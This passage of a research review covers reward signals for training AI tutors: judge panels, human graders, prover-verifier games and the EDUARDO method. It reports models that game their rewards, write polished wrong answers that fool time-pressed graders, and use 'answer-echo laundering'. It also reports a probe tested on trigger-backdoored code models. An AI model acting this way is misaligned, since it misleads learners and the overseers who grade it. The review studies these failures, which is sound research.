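Part of the damage came from making the jury so strict. A looser jury, which accepted as many wrong answers as single judges do at a moderate threshold, rejected only two of the twelve for Qwen and four for Llama, while the single judges rejected four to eight. The looser jury might have preserved more of the category, though nobody trained a model with it. But in the hand-set experiment, four rejections were enough for Llama to lose most of the category.

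The older case for combining judges came from experiments with reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models that differed only in their random seeds, and used a much larger model's scores as the measure of true quality. Optimizing for the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement, worked better than optimizing for one model's score. With reinforcement learning, a small penalty for drifting from the original model was also needed to keep true quality from falling as the score rose. Using the lowest score protects against an overrated answer only if at least one of the five models doesn't overrate it.

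Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that ensembles of reward models worked better when the members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. Even so, assistants trained on these ensembles overused formulaic answer formats, because all the reward models had similar error patterns. In the mathematical account in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026), averaging removes independent errors, but the trained model converges on whatever bias the members share.

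### What recent mixed panels add

A standard formula estimates how many independent votes a panel is worth:

effective votes = number of judges ÷ (1 + (number of judges − 1) × average error correlation)

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine judges from seven model families how pairs of sentences relate logically. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel was worth about as much as 2.2 independent votes, or 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39). The panel matched the best single judge on one dataset and did 2.5 to 6.5 points worse on three others, including one that compared chatbot replies. On the first dataset, the judges were wrong 9% of the time even when all nine agreed. But finding the best single judge takes labelled examples, so a panel can still be a reasonable choice for a developer who has none.

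More accurate judges can share even more of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which averaged 92% accuracy on one set of comparisons. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three judges were equivalent to only 1.4 independent votes. A mixed panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8, but its majority vote was slightly less accurate than that of the three frontier judges alone (91.5% against 93.3%). On a set of safety comparisons, the mixed panel was more accurate, with 71.3% against 68.0% for the three judges.

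Rubric scoring is closer to how judges grade tutors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) combined rubric judges into juries by taking their median score. None of the juries clearly beat the most accurate single judge on any of the seven sets of ratings.

Some developers require unanimity instead of a majority, as TutorRL does with its four verdicts. *Narrowing the Gap* (2025) used the same rule to evaluate explanations for learners, counting a criterion as met only if three different models agreed. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested unanimity as a training reward on school maths problems, with judges from three model families and no reference answers. The share of wrong answers that all three judges accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while the model's accuracy stayed the same. A larger judge not used in training also accepted more wrong answers, with its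 share rising from 56% to 85%.

Zhou measured these acceptances on new problems, which seems to contradict the finding that rewarded wrong answers don't carry over to new questions. The difference may be that the maths models wrote out some working, so they could learn a convincing way to present any wrong answer, while the trivia models wrote only a few words. Tutoring is closer to the maths case.

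### A stronger judge or the right answer?

Yue and Vance tested both options on four combinations of model and question set. These are the average rewards on new questions, on the same 100-point scale:

| Grader | Average reward | Former-state capitals refused (Qwen, Llama) |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge, lenient | 64.7 | 0%, 0% |
| Small judge, strict | 65.1 | 82%, 98% |
| Answer key | 67.5 | 0%, 2% |
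| Untrained model's own majority answer | 68.2 | 9%, 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no reference | 70.7 | 0%, 0% |
| Small judge, lenient, with the reference | 71.2 | 0%, 0% |

Showing the small judge the answer raised the reward by more than six points and put the judge about level with Sonnet, a far stronger model. The half-point difference between the two is too small to rank them, particularly because Sonnet also helped decide which answers counted as right. The averages leave out a few runs in which the model ended up saying "I don't know" to almost everything.

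Grading against the answer key scored lower because it relies on matching text. On one question set, it rejected more than a third of the right answers, which often led the model to refuse every question. Rewarding a model for agreeing with its own majority answer needs no labels or judge and did surprisingly well, but it fails when the model is consistently wrong. For example, a tutor that always made the same misdiagnosis would be rewarded for it.

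A reference answer doesn't make a judge safe at every setting. When the researchers applied the strict 35% cut to the small judge with the reference, Llama refused nearly three-quarters of the former-state capitals, although strictness alone explains much of that. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a model added brackets and HTML tags to its solutions, which raised its score from a very small judge even though the judge had the reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) found that judges often fail to follow a reference that conflicts with what they learned in training.

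A judge without a reference answer can work out its own first. When Zhou told a judge to recompute the solution and reject anything doubtful, it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1% of them. This method requires a judge that can solve the problem and a problem with a single answer. It might work for checking the mathematics in a hint, but not for judging whether the hint is good, because there is no single good hint.

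### What this suggests for tutors

The trivia models had an explicit way to abstain, which tutors usually lack. Yue and Vance also looked for a similar effect in open-ended requests, but could not test for it because the judges' rejections there did not cluster by category. Applying their results to tutoring is therefore an inference.

The inference is strongest for style, because a tutor can use praise, length or a closing question with any student, as Tio and colleagues' tutor did with praise. Subject knowledge probably carries over much less. A judge that is good at algebra can keep false explanations from earning rewards, but the tutor may still be unable to diagnose a new algebra mistake. TutorRL's results are compatible with this, since training made its replies sound more like a teacher's without making it better at locating mistakes.

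A judge that is weak in one topic could distort how the tutor teaches that topic. If the judge kept rejecting correct explanations of dividing by a fraction, the tutor might learn to ask "Can you go through your steps again?" whenever the subject came up, even though it could still explain the method. If such lessons made up 2% of the total, the average score would barely change. A developer would have to compare the share of generic replies topic by topic to notice the problem.

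## Human graders misled by wrong answers, and a checker trained against a misleading explainer

A developer who distrusts language-model judges could have people grade the tutor instead. But people also accept wrong answers that sound right, and a model trained on their ratings might learn to write more of them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks outside tutoring in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually means training a language model against a reward model that has learned from people's ratings.

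### Three minutes to check an answer

In the reading task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) and argued for its choice. The 35 graders, most of them teachers, writers, editors or college students, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. Graders earned more for correct decisions and didn't know whether an answer came from the model before or after training.

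The reading model was trained against one of two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on arguments about such passages, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare replies from two models. Programs were rewarded for passing a problem's two simplest tests, because graders in a pilot had mostly relied on two or three simple tests.

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
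|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers that graders approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Graders' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers hardly became more accurate. With the task-specific reward, the graders did worse than chance. They put no less effort into grading the trained model's answers, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both times and spent slightly longer on its programs.

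Wen and colleagues also trained models with a perfect reward, given only for correct answers. Accuracy improved, and the graders' false-positive rate rose much less. This suggests that the models learned to be persuasive from flaws in the original rewards rather than from reinforcement learning alone.

### How the wrong answers became more convincing

Before training, the reading model often undermined its own wrong answers. It might argue for one option and end up defending the other, or invent irrelevant evidence. After training, it still invented evidence, but in ways that fitted its argument. It also picked out real fragments of the passage that seemed to support the wrong option, and its logical gaps were harder to see. One grader agreed with a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up.

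The trained model's programs made fewer of the mistakes that graders look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. They were also harder to read, so graders relied on their own tests, and wrong programs often passed all of those tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the grader wrote but only 26.8% of the problem's full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set, but its clear structure made the error easier to find and the program easier to reject.

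The same kind of polish would help Reply C, the false explanation in the fraction example, because a hurried grader might stop reading after its sensible first step.

### A reward model that never saw the story

The training behind these striking human results has serious problems. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, inspected the original code and found that neither reward model for the reading task received the passage, so neither could check whether an answer was right. The model in training received only the beginning of the passage. GPT-4o judged that this left out necessary information in 86–88% of the examples, so the model could rarely work out the right answer, though it could still learn to argue well.

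Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. They gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they kept the other changes but cut the passage again, the model learned little, but reward did not rise while accuracy fell, as it had originally. So the missing text may not be the only reason for the original result.

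They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human grading. The programming task had a milder version of the problem, with about a third of the prompts cut short. Wen and colleagues told them the limited information was deliberate, because real graders don't have time to check everything either, but their paper doesn't mention this choice.

The original study remains good evidence that people accept polished wrong answers under time pressure, but it is much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such answers. Still, graders in tutoring sometimes also lack the information they need to detect an error. TutorRL's judge, for example, never received the correct answer.

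Graders of tutoring usually have less to read than a 5,000-token passage, which should help. But KMP-Bench and TutorRL both present flawed lessons as good examples, even though their researchers had no time limit.

### Training a checker against a misleading explainer

Another approach is to train models to write explanations whose errors are easier to catch. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using models from the GPT-4 family and primary-school maths problems with known answers. A large model, the "prover", writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the "verifier", scores how likely they are to be correct. In the main experiments, the verifier's original training used about a thousandth as much computing power as the prover's.

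The explainer plays two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful role calls for a correct solution. The misleading role calls for a subtle flaw that changes the answer, which the prompt presents to the model as a study aid. Training alternates between the two models:

1. The checker learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones. Its loss is essentially the standard one for reward models, with "correct" in place of "preferred".
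2. The explainer practises both roles with reinforcement learning, using the checker's scores.
3. The new solutions, labelled as correct or incorrect, join the checker's training data for the next round.

Both models restart from their original weights each round, so only the checker's training data changes between rounds. Wrong solutions that fooled the checker in one round become training examples, labelled as wrong, in the next.

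To calculate the reward, the researchers take several solutions to the same problem in the same role and subtract their average score from each one. A solution at or below the average earns −1. A solution above the average earns the difference if it fits the role, and loses the same amount if it doesn't. Here are invented scores for one group, with the rewards under each role:

| Solution | Checker's score | Score minus average | Reward if helpful | Reward if misleading |
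|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | 3 | +2 | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong but plausible | 2 | +1 | −1 | +1 |
| Correct but muddled | 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Obviously wrong | −1 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In the helpful role, the explainer has to be correct and also convince a weaker model. The muddled solution has the right answer but doesn't convince that model, so it earns no more than the plausible wrong one.

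Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that seemed more sensible but worked worse. It gave the checker's score if the solution fitted the role and a fixed penalty otherwise. They suspect that the helpful and misleading solutions quickly developed different styles, so the checker could sort them without checking the maths. In support of this, a very small model could easily tell the two roles apart throughout that training, but with the first reward it could hardly do so by the final round. A judge trained on good and bad lessons that differ in style could likewise learn to sort them by style instead of by how well they teach.

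The checker's size also mattered. A checker with a ten-thousandth of the explainer's computing power made training unstable and led to poor solutions. A checker the same size as the explainer did not become harder to fool over the rounds, perhaps because the explainer could predict its mistakes. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that better training settings might have fixed either problem.

### What people could check, and what it cost

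Seventy-five people had up to 45 seconds to judge each solution, without a calculator or scratch paper. The researchers excluded four people whose verdicts were no better than chance, which left about 16,000 judgements.

Training the explainer only for correct answers made its solutions long, repetitive and eventually close to unintelligible. According to OpenAI's summary of the research, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people made nearly twice as many errors judging these solutions as they did judging those from a less heavily trained explainer. When the explainer was trained with the checker, people judged the helpful explainer's solutions faster and more accurately over successive rounds. By the end, the answers had improved, and people judged the solutions about as accurately as the model's original ones.

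In a pilot with ten people, the misleading solutions became harder to catch over the rounds. The pilot was flawed, though, because participants saw the rounds in order over about a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected their results.

OpenAI reports that the method improved accuracy in solving the problems only half as much as training for correct answers alone. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the final accuracies at 60% and 80%, respectively.

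Kim and Lee avoided this loss by dividing the work between two models. One learns only to solve problems. The other, a "translator", rewrites each solution so that a small checker can verify it, and loses reward if it changes the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were correct. Their version of the original method reached only 22.3%, though they acknowledge this may be partly because the model had no room to reason before writing its solution.

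A translator could also make the solver's wrong answers more convincing. Kim and Lee's reward discourages this, because the translator never gets a positive reward in its faithful role when the solver is wrong. They didn't test the translations on people, so it is unclear whether a student or teacher would find them easier to check.

### Checking each step

The misleading solutions also suggest how to look for errors. In a problem that OpenAI published, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. An early misleading solution correctly gives Shawna's age as 9 but then claims that 5 × 9 is 36. A later one uses the father's multiplier to calculate Shawna's age as 3 × 5 = 15, then correctly multiplies 15 by 5 to get 75. All the arithmetic in the later solution is right, so a grader has to compare it with the problem to find the mistake.

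Kirchner and colleagues had GPT-4 score small portions of each solution separately. Over the rounds, the average score of the misleading solutions rose, but the score of their worst portion stayed very low. The explainer was placing one bad step among more and more good ones. A solution with nine valid steps and one false one scores 90% on average, but is rejected if it is judged by its lowest-scoring step.

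This is promising for tutoring, but a step-by-step judge would also need to check whether each step follows from the previous one and from the student's problem. In Reply C, "use sixths" is good advice, 1/6 + 1/6 = 2/6 is true, and 2/6 simplifies to 1/3, so each step passes when read alone. The mistake is between the first two steps, where 1/2 and 1/3 both become 1/6.

Human labelling is expensive. Kirchner and colleagues note that earlier work trained maths models on human labels for every step, whereas their method needs only the final answers.

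### Critics that help the grader

A grader with little time could get help from a critic, a language model that points out possible errors. For Reply C, the critic might write that 1/2 equals 3/6, not 1/6. The teacher can then check that one claim instead of the whole explanation. A false alarm takes a few seconds to check, but if the critic misses the error, the teacher may become more confident in the reply because nothing was flagged.

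Wen and colleagues reviewed several such aids, including written critiques, automatic test cases and debates between models, and found that most of the research had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that catches ordinary errors may do much worse on those that remain after a model has trained against human ratings. Kirchner and colleagues suggest using the misleading explainer's solutions to train critics, which could help them catch these remaining errors.

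Debate has a mixed record. Kirchner and colleagues cite one experiment in which debates between people did not make hurried graders more accurate. In another, graders did better with a debate than with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

A detector that works on planted deception may also fail on errors that arise in training. Wen and colleagues tested a probe, a small classifier run on a model's internal activity. It spotted flawed programs almost perfectly when they came from a model that other researchers had trained to write them when a trigger appeared, but it did little better than chance on the programs from Wen and colleagues' own experiment.

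### Why a checkable explanation may not teach

Kirchner and colleagues prompted the explainer to maximise the user's understanding, but based its reward only on the correctness of the answer and the checker's score, neither of which measures understanding. The human graders likewise judged only whether a solution was correct.

At best, this training produces a complete solution with clear steps, which is close to Reply D, the true explanation that did the work for the student. Reply A is the best response to the student's first mistake, but it contains no solution to check. The checker also never receives the student's work, so an explanation can score well while ignoring the mistake.

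The people in the experiment could recognise valid primary-school maths. But a student who believes that you add fractions by adding the tops and adding the bottoms may reject a correct step because it conflicts with that belief. For a tutor, the method is most useful for checking the maths in an explanation, after something else has determined that the student needs an explanation.

### Errors planted in a statistics tutor

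In *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, Li, Song and colleagues (2025) tested whether learners notice a tutor's false statements. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics and programmed it to make specific factual errors. The 177 participants, a mix of college students and adult learners, could use the chatbot, an online textbook and a search engine while working on practice problems. Every chatbot reply had a button for reporting problems, and participants could earn a small bonus for using it.

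On average, learners had about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an announcement from Li's university. Learners who encountered errors got 25–30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60–66% in a group whose chatbot made none. Some learners may have noticed errors without reporting them, but the difference in accuracy suggests that most did not notice them. The study was quasi-experimental, so differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

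Some learners checked a reply only when it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for someone new to the subject. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. Learners who trusted it less reported more errors, while non-native English speakers and people with little experience of chatbots reported fewer.

Changing the style of the replies helped somewhat. A follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), found that shorter replies made learners better at detecting errors of logic but did not make them consult other resources more. A chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, and so didn't indicate which replies to doubt, led fewer learners to adopt its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

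Other studies suggest that the type of error matters. *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) sorted the errors in AI feedback on a mock statistics exam into technical slips, such as a refusal to accept 0.30 euros for 30 cents, which students can easily spot, and misleading explanations of concepts, which are subtler. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites earlier research that students have more trouble detecting feedback that calls a wrong answer right. Unlike the rejection of a correct answer, praise for a wrong one gives the student no reason to object.

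A programming student in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026) had this experience without any planted error. The student said that a piece of code removed everything except strings from a list, when it removed the strings. The AI tutor marked this description as conceptually correct, and the student realised the mistake only after the tutor showed model answers.

In *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT* (2025), programming students struggled to tell whether ChatGPT's feedback on programs was correct unless the feedback and the code were simple. Many of those who judged it correctly had run the code. A student learning fractions has no equally quick test, though comparing 2/5 with 1/2 is nearly as quick.

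Undetected errors can also have effects after the conversation ends. *Don’t be Fooled* (2024) found that incorrect AI explanations left people with poorer knowledge once they had stopped working with the AI.

Professional tutors should catch more errors than learners do, but measuring the difference would require planting errors. In a British classroom trial described in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 messages drafted by Google's LearnLM. Nobody had planted errors, so the number they missed is unknown. Even if they caught only 15%, as the statistics learners did, the total would be about 33 messages, or 0.9%. The low rate of factual errors is therefore fairly credible, but it doesn't cover wrong diagnoses or badly timed help.

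### What this means for ratings by students and crowdworkers

A student's thumbs-up is weak evidence that an explanation is correct. The student who wrote 2/5 is unlikely to notice that Reply B confirmed a mistake, and is likely to enjoy the praise.

Suppose raters compare Reply A, the plain diagnosis, with Reply C, the polished false explanation. If 15% notice the error and choose A while the rest choose C, a reward model that fits these choices exactly will score C about 1.7 points above A, because σ(1.73) = 0.85. A tutor model trained on those scores will learn to prefer the false explanation.

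More ratings won't fix this, because they only measure the same preference more precisely. A majority vote makes it worse. If three raters choose independently, the majority will prefer C about 94% of the time, compared with 85% for a single rater. These numbers are only illustrative, because the 15% figure comes from error reports, not from comparisons of replies. Voting helps when each rater is right more often than not, so the developer needs to establish that first.

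Hiring careful crowdworkers may not be enough either. Wen and colleagues screened their graders with practice questions and removed those who blindly agreed with the model, but those who remained still accepted many wrong answers. A developer can test raters the way it would test a judge, by giving them some polished replies with known errors.

The rating form can also make false statements easier to catch. Petukhova and colleagues gave their raters a correct solution and told them that a strong reply must first be factually correct. Raters chose reasons for their preference from a list that included factual errors, and they could skip a dialogue if they thought the supplied solution was wrong. But a rater still has to understand the student's mistake to recognise a wrong diagnosis. Students' own ratings are more useful for what they can observe directly, such as whether a reply confused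 or discouraged them.

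## EDUARDO, which tests the student on a new problem without the tutor's words

Judges and human raters assess what a tutor says, but a developer could instead reward what the student can do afterwards. TutorRL does this, but it tests the student on the problem they have just discussed, with the tutor's words still in view, so a student who copies the answer passes. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, October 2026), by a team that overlaps with TutorRL's, describes EDUARDO, a training method that gives the student a new problem and hides everything the tutor wrote. This change alone did not stop the tutor from giving away solutions.

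### A new problem and the student's own notes

The dataset has 8,671 pairs of maths problems, and the two problems in each pair share a solution structure. The tutor and student discuss the first problem, and the student then takes a near-transfer test on the second. In one pair, the first problem asks for m² − 2m + 1, where m is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0. Since m² − 2m equals 7, the answer is 8. The second problem asks for r² − 5r + 10, where r is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0. The same method gives 14, so memorising the first answer doesn't help the student solve the second problem.

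Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote each new problem by changing the numbers or the story in an original one. It then solved the new problems in fresh sessions, and the researchers kept only those where the two answers matched. This check misses errors that the model makes both times. The student also attempted every problem 16 times before any tutoring, and the researchers rejected new problems that were too easy or differed too much in difficulty from the original. On average, the student solved 28.9% of the original training problems and 28.0% of the new ones.

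The student is Llama-3.1-8B, as in TutorRL. It starts the conversation with its first thoughts about the problem. The tutor, which is not given the answer, can send up to 11 messages. Afterwards, software replaces each of the tutor's messages with "(hidden)". The student sees only its own messages and the new problem, which it attempts 16 times.

Suppose the tutor sends Reply D, the full solution to 1/2 + 1/3, and the student answers "yes". In TutorRL's test, the student could copy 5/6. In EDUARDO's test, it would have to add two other fractions, with notes containing only its original mistake and the word "yes". If the tutor had instead led the student to write "the pieces are different sizes, so I need to cut both into sixths", the notes would also contain that sentence, which could help with the new problem.

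A tutor can get around the mask by having the student write down the tutor's words. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which the researchers call "answer-echo laundering". Other tutors sent messages with no content and were rewarded for progress the student made alone.

### Two gates and the reward

A judge, Qwen3.6-27B, therefore checks each dialogue against two pass/fail gates. It votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. Unlike TutorRL's judge, it is given the correct answer.

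A lesson fails the handover gate if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out the solution and leaves the student only arithmetic. It fails even if the tutor phrases any of this as a question.

A lesson fails the correctness gate if the tutor says something false, confirms a wrong step, rejects a right one, or leaves a student's mistake unaddressed until the end. It also fails if the tutor asks the student to repeat the tutor's words or never engages with the problem.

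Reply A, the plain diagnosis, is the only one of the four fraction replies that passes both gates when the judge is accurate. Reply B confirms a mistake, Reply C contains a false statement, and Reply D gives the student the solution. Under a veto for errors alone, Reply D earned as much credit as Reply A.

The reward for a lesson that passes depends on the student's normalised gain:

gain = (solve rate after − solve rate before) ÷ (1 − solve rate before)

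The division adjusts for how much room the student had to improve. Going from 0.25 to 0.55 is a gain of 0.30 ÷ 0.75 = 0.40, and so is going from 0.70 to 0.82. If the student does worse, the formula leaves out the division, so a fall from 0.55 to 0.25 counts as −0.30. The full reward is:

- gain × efficiency, if the lesson passes both gates and the gain is positive
- gain, if the lesson passes both gates and the gain is zero or negative
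- −0.2, if the lesson fails either gate

Efficiency is 1 unless the tutor exceeds 150 tokens per visible message or 512 tokens of private reasoning per turn. If every visible message were twice the limit, efficiency would be 0.5, and a gain of 0.40 would earn 0.20.

The −0.2 penalty for a lesson containing a false statement is mild compared with ClinTutor-R1's −15, and it doesn't always rank that lesson last. A student who solves half of such problems on average will solve four or fewer out of 16 about 4% of the time. When that happens, a lesson with no false statements earns −0.25 or less, which is below the −0.2 for a lesson with one.

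### The same gain with twice the handover

To test what each part contributes, Macina and colleagues trained a tutor with four billion parameters using the full method, then trained three more with one part removed from each. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored complete dialogues on 494 unused problems, rating teaching and correctness from 1 to 5. Ped-RM, which scores how teacher-like a single reply is, compared the tutors' replies with human teachers' replies at the same points in dialogues from MathDial and Eedi, a maths learning platform.

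| | Full method | No gates | No new problem | No mask* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on the new problem | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Dialogues with a handover | 31% | 61% | 47% | 13% |
| Teaching | 3.66 | 2.80 | 2.72 | 3.18 |
| Correctness | 4.19 | 3.43 | 3.30 | 3.99 |
| Ped-RM wins, MathDial | 78% | 65% | 56% | 65% |
| Ped-RM wins, Eedi | 72% | 74% | 65% | 59% |

\* Unreliable because of empty messages and dialogues cut short.

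All four tutors produced almost the same gain, so a developer who looked only at the gain could not tell them apart. But the tutor without the gates gave away the solution in 61% of dialogues, about twice as often as the tutor with the full method.

The student seems to reach a gain of about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it. One likely reason is that a student often restates what the tutor has just explained, and the mask doesn't remove the restatement. The student may also need little help to make some progress. The untrained version of this tutor produced a gain of 0.10 even though 70% of its messages were empty because its private reasoning had used up the space. The study has no comparison in which the student works alone for the same number of turns, which would show how much of the gain comes from tutoring.

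The researchers write that "a behavior that costs nothing is not unlearned". EDUARDO trains with a variant of GRPO. Suppose the tutor gives away the solution in eight of 16 lessons on the same problem and guides the student in the other eight, and every lesson produces a gain of 0.24. Because the gains are equal, every advantage is zero and training discourages neither behaviour. If the gates catch every lesson in which the tutor gives away the solution, those eight lessons earn −0.20 instead. The group's mean is then 0.02 and its standard deviation 0.22, so giving away the solution gets an advantage of −1 and guiding gets +1.

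The new test removes the incentive to tell the student the answer but adds no incentive to stop. A model already trained to answer questions starts with a strong tendency to do so. This experiment can't show whether the 61% is what remained of that tendency or an increase, because the untrained tutor sent too many empty messages for a fair comparison.

Macina and colleagues conclude that the gates determine whether the tutor tells the student the answer, while the new problem and the mask shape how it teaches. Their results suggest that the new problem also affects whether the tutor tells, because handovers rose to 47% without it even though both gates were still in place. If the test repeats the tutored problem, a student who has written down the tutor's answer can copy it from the notes, so the reward again favours telling and the gates have to counteract that incentive.

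The 13% handover rate without masking, apparently the best result, is unreliable because 27% of that tutor's messages were empty and 40% of its dialogues ran out of space before they finished. An empty message can't give anything away. The researchers flag any tutor for which either figure exceeds 15% and warn that its handover rate and gain are too low. Handover may have been rarer without the mask, but this run can't show whether it was.

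They also trained each version only once, at one model size. TutorRL's leak rate rose by eight points between two neighbouring penalty settings when it should have fallen, so differences of that size can come from variation between training runs. The 30-point rise without the gates is much harder to explain that way than the 16-point rise without the new problem.

Even with the full method, this tutor gave away the solution in almost a third of dialogues. The training judge may have missed these cases, or the tutor may have needed more training. The paper doesn't report how often the judge passes a dialogue in which the tutor gives away the solution, which would help distinguish these explanations.

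### What improved in the largest tutor, and what got worse

Macina and colleagues used the same settings for tutors with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters. The largest, EDUARDO-27B, started from Qwen3.8-27B:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the new problem | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Dialogues with a handover | 9% | 9% |
| Teaching | 4.20 | 4.50 |
| Factual correctness | 4.77 | 4.56 |
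| Ped-RM wins, MathDial | 82% | 89% |
| Ped-RM wins, Eedi | 84% | 82% |
| TutorMoments: support | 0.60 | 0.96 |
| TutorMoments: push | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| TutorMoments: restraint | 0.52 | 0.76 |

The TutorMoments scores, which come from replays of real lessons, improved most. In the training environment, teaching improved but factual correctness fell slightly, even though the tutor was supposed to lose its reward for making a false statement. The paper gives no margin of error for this drop. The correctness score also covers whether the tutor's language suits the student, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean the tutor made more false statements. Correctness hardly changed on single replies to MathDial and Eedi students.

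One possible cause is that the tutor reasons less before it speaks. Its private reasoning in the training environment fell from 427 to 57 tokens per turn, far below the level at which the reward penalises length. Shorter reasoning gets the student a faster reply, but a tutor that has worked through less of the problem may overlook a mistake. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

The dialogues also became longer. The average number of tutor turns rose from 7.1 before training to 9.5 after, and the share of dialogues the tutor ended fell from 82% to 53%. Perhaps the tutor learned to keep the student writing, because every extra message adds to the notes for the test.

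The TutorMoments scores come from 100 moments and use a different simulated student and judge from the original study, so they can't be compared with the earlier figures for other models. Under the plain prompt, EDUARDO-27B scored highest on support and restraint and second to Claude Opus 4.8 on push. But the untrained model scored 0.90, 0.60 and 0.81 when the prompt stated the rubric, so on push and restraint the prompt alone raised scores more than training did. With the same rubric prompt, EDUARDO-27B scored higher than the untrained model, at 0.98, 0.67 and 0.86, though the leading commercial models given that prompt pushed students appropriately more often than it did.

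Training changed what the tutor did during these lessons:

| Share of tutor's moves | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking for a justification | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Affirming | 1.7% | 2.0% |

Asking for a justification is not explicitly part of the reward. The tutor probably learned to do it because it gets students to write down reasoning they can reuse. This is a promising result for a method that rewards outcomes. Affirmation hardly changed, as expected, since the reward neither favours nor penalises it.

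The rate of assigning independent work fell to 0.0%. Macina and colleagues explain that gradually withdrawing support helps over several problems, while each training dialogue covers only one. But by the logic of the ablation, the move should have survived if it had merely gone unrewarded. It probably lowered the reward, because it took up a turn the tutor could have used to draw out notes. A student who never works alone may come to depend on the tutor's next question.

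In a published example, the student needs the third term of the sequence 2, 6, ?, in which each term is three times the previous one. The untrained model's reply states that tripling 2 gives 6 and prompts the student for what to do to the 6. EDUARDO-27B prompts the student for the second term, then the rule, then how to find the third term. The researchers count this as letting the student drive the steps. A teacher might object that the question already gives the second term and that three prompts are a lot of help for multiplying 6 by 3.

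### Good single replies from tutors that give away solutions

Macina and colleagues also tested TutorRL-7B in their environment. It gave away the solution in 83% of dialogues, compared with 93% for the untrained model it came from. In the original study, Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reported 10.6% for their tutor with λ = 0.75 and 29.3% for the same untrained model.

The two tests differ in several ways:

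| | Original test | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Gemma3-27B | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Limit on messages | 16 in total | 21 in total |
| Who starts | Student or tutor | Student |
| Naming the method before the student's first attempt | Not explicitly banned | Counts as handover |

The tutor's instructions also differ. The untrained model is identical in both tests, yet its rate rose from 29% to 93%, so most of the increase must come from the setting, and the re-test doesn't show that the original measurements were wrong. But the benefit of TutorRL's training depends heavily on how a handover is defined, since training reduced the rate by nearly two-thirds under the original rule and by about a tenth in the re-test.

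Ped-RM scored TutorRL-7B's replies above human teachers' replies in 67% of MathDial comparisons, compared with 60% for its base model. But the two models' gains on the new problem were nearly identical, at 0.13 and 0.14.

Qwen3-14B, before any tutoring training, is a more extreme case. It gave away the solution in 98% of full dialogues, but Ped-RM scored its replies above the human teacher's in 70% of MathDial comparisons. These figures come from different settings. The 98% covers entire conversations with a simulated student about harder problems, and a conversation counts if the model gives away the solution at any point. The 70% covers single replies in the middle of lessons that a human teacher had been leading. The model also carries a truncation warning because 26% of its full dialogues were cut short, so the 98% may be too low.

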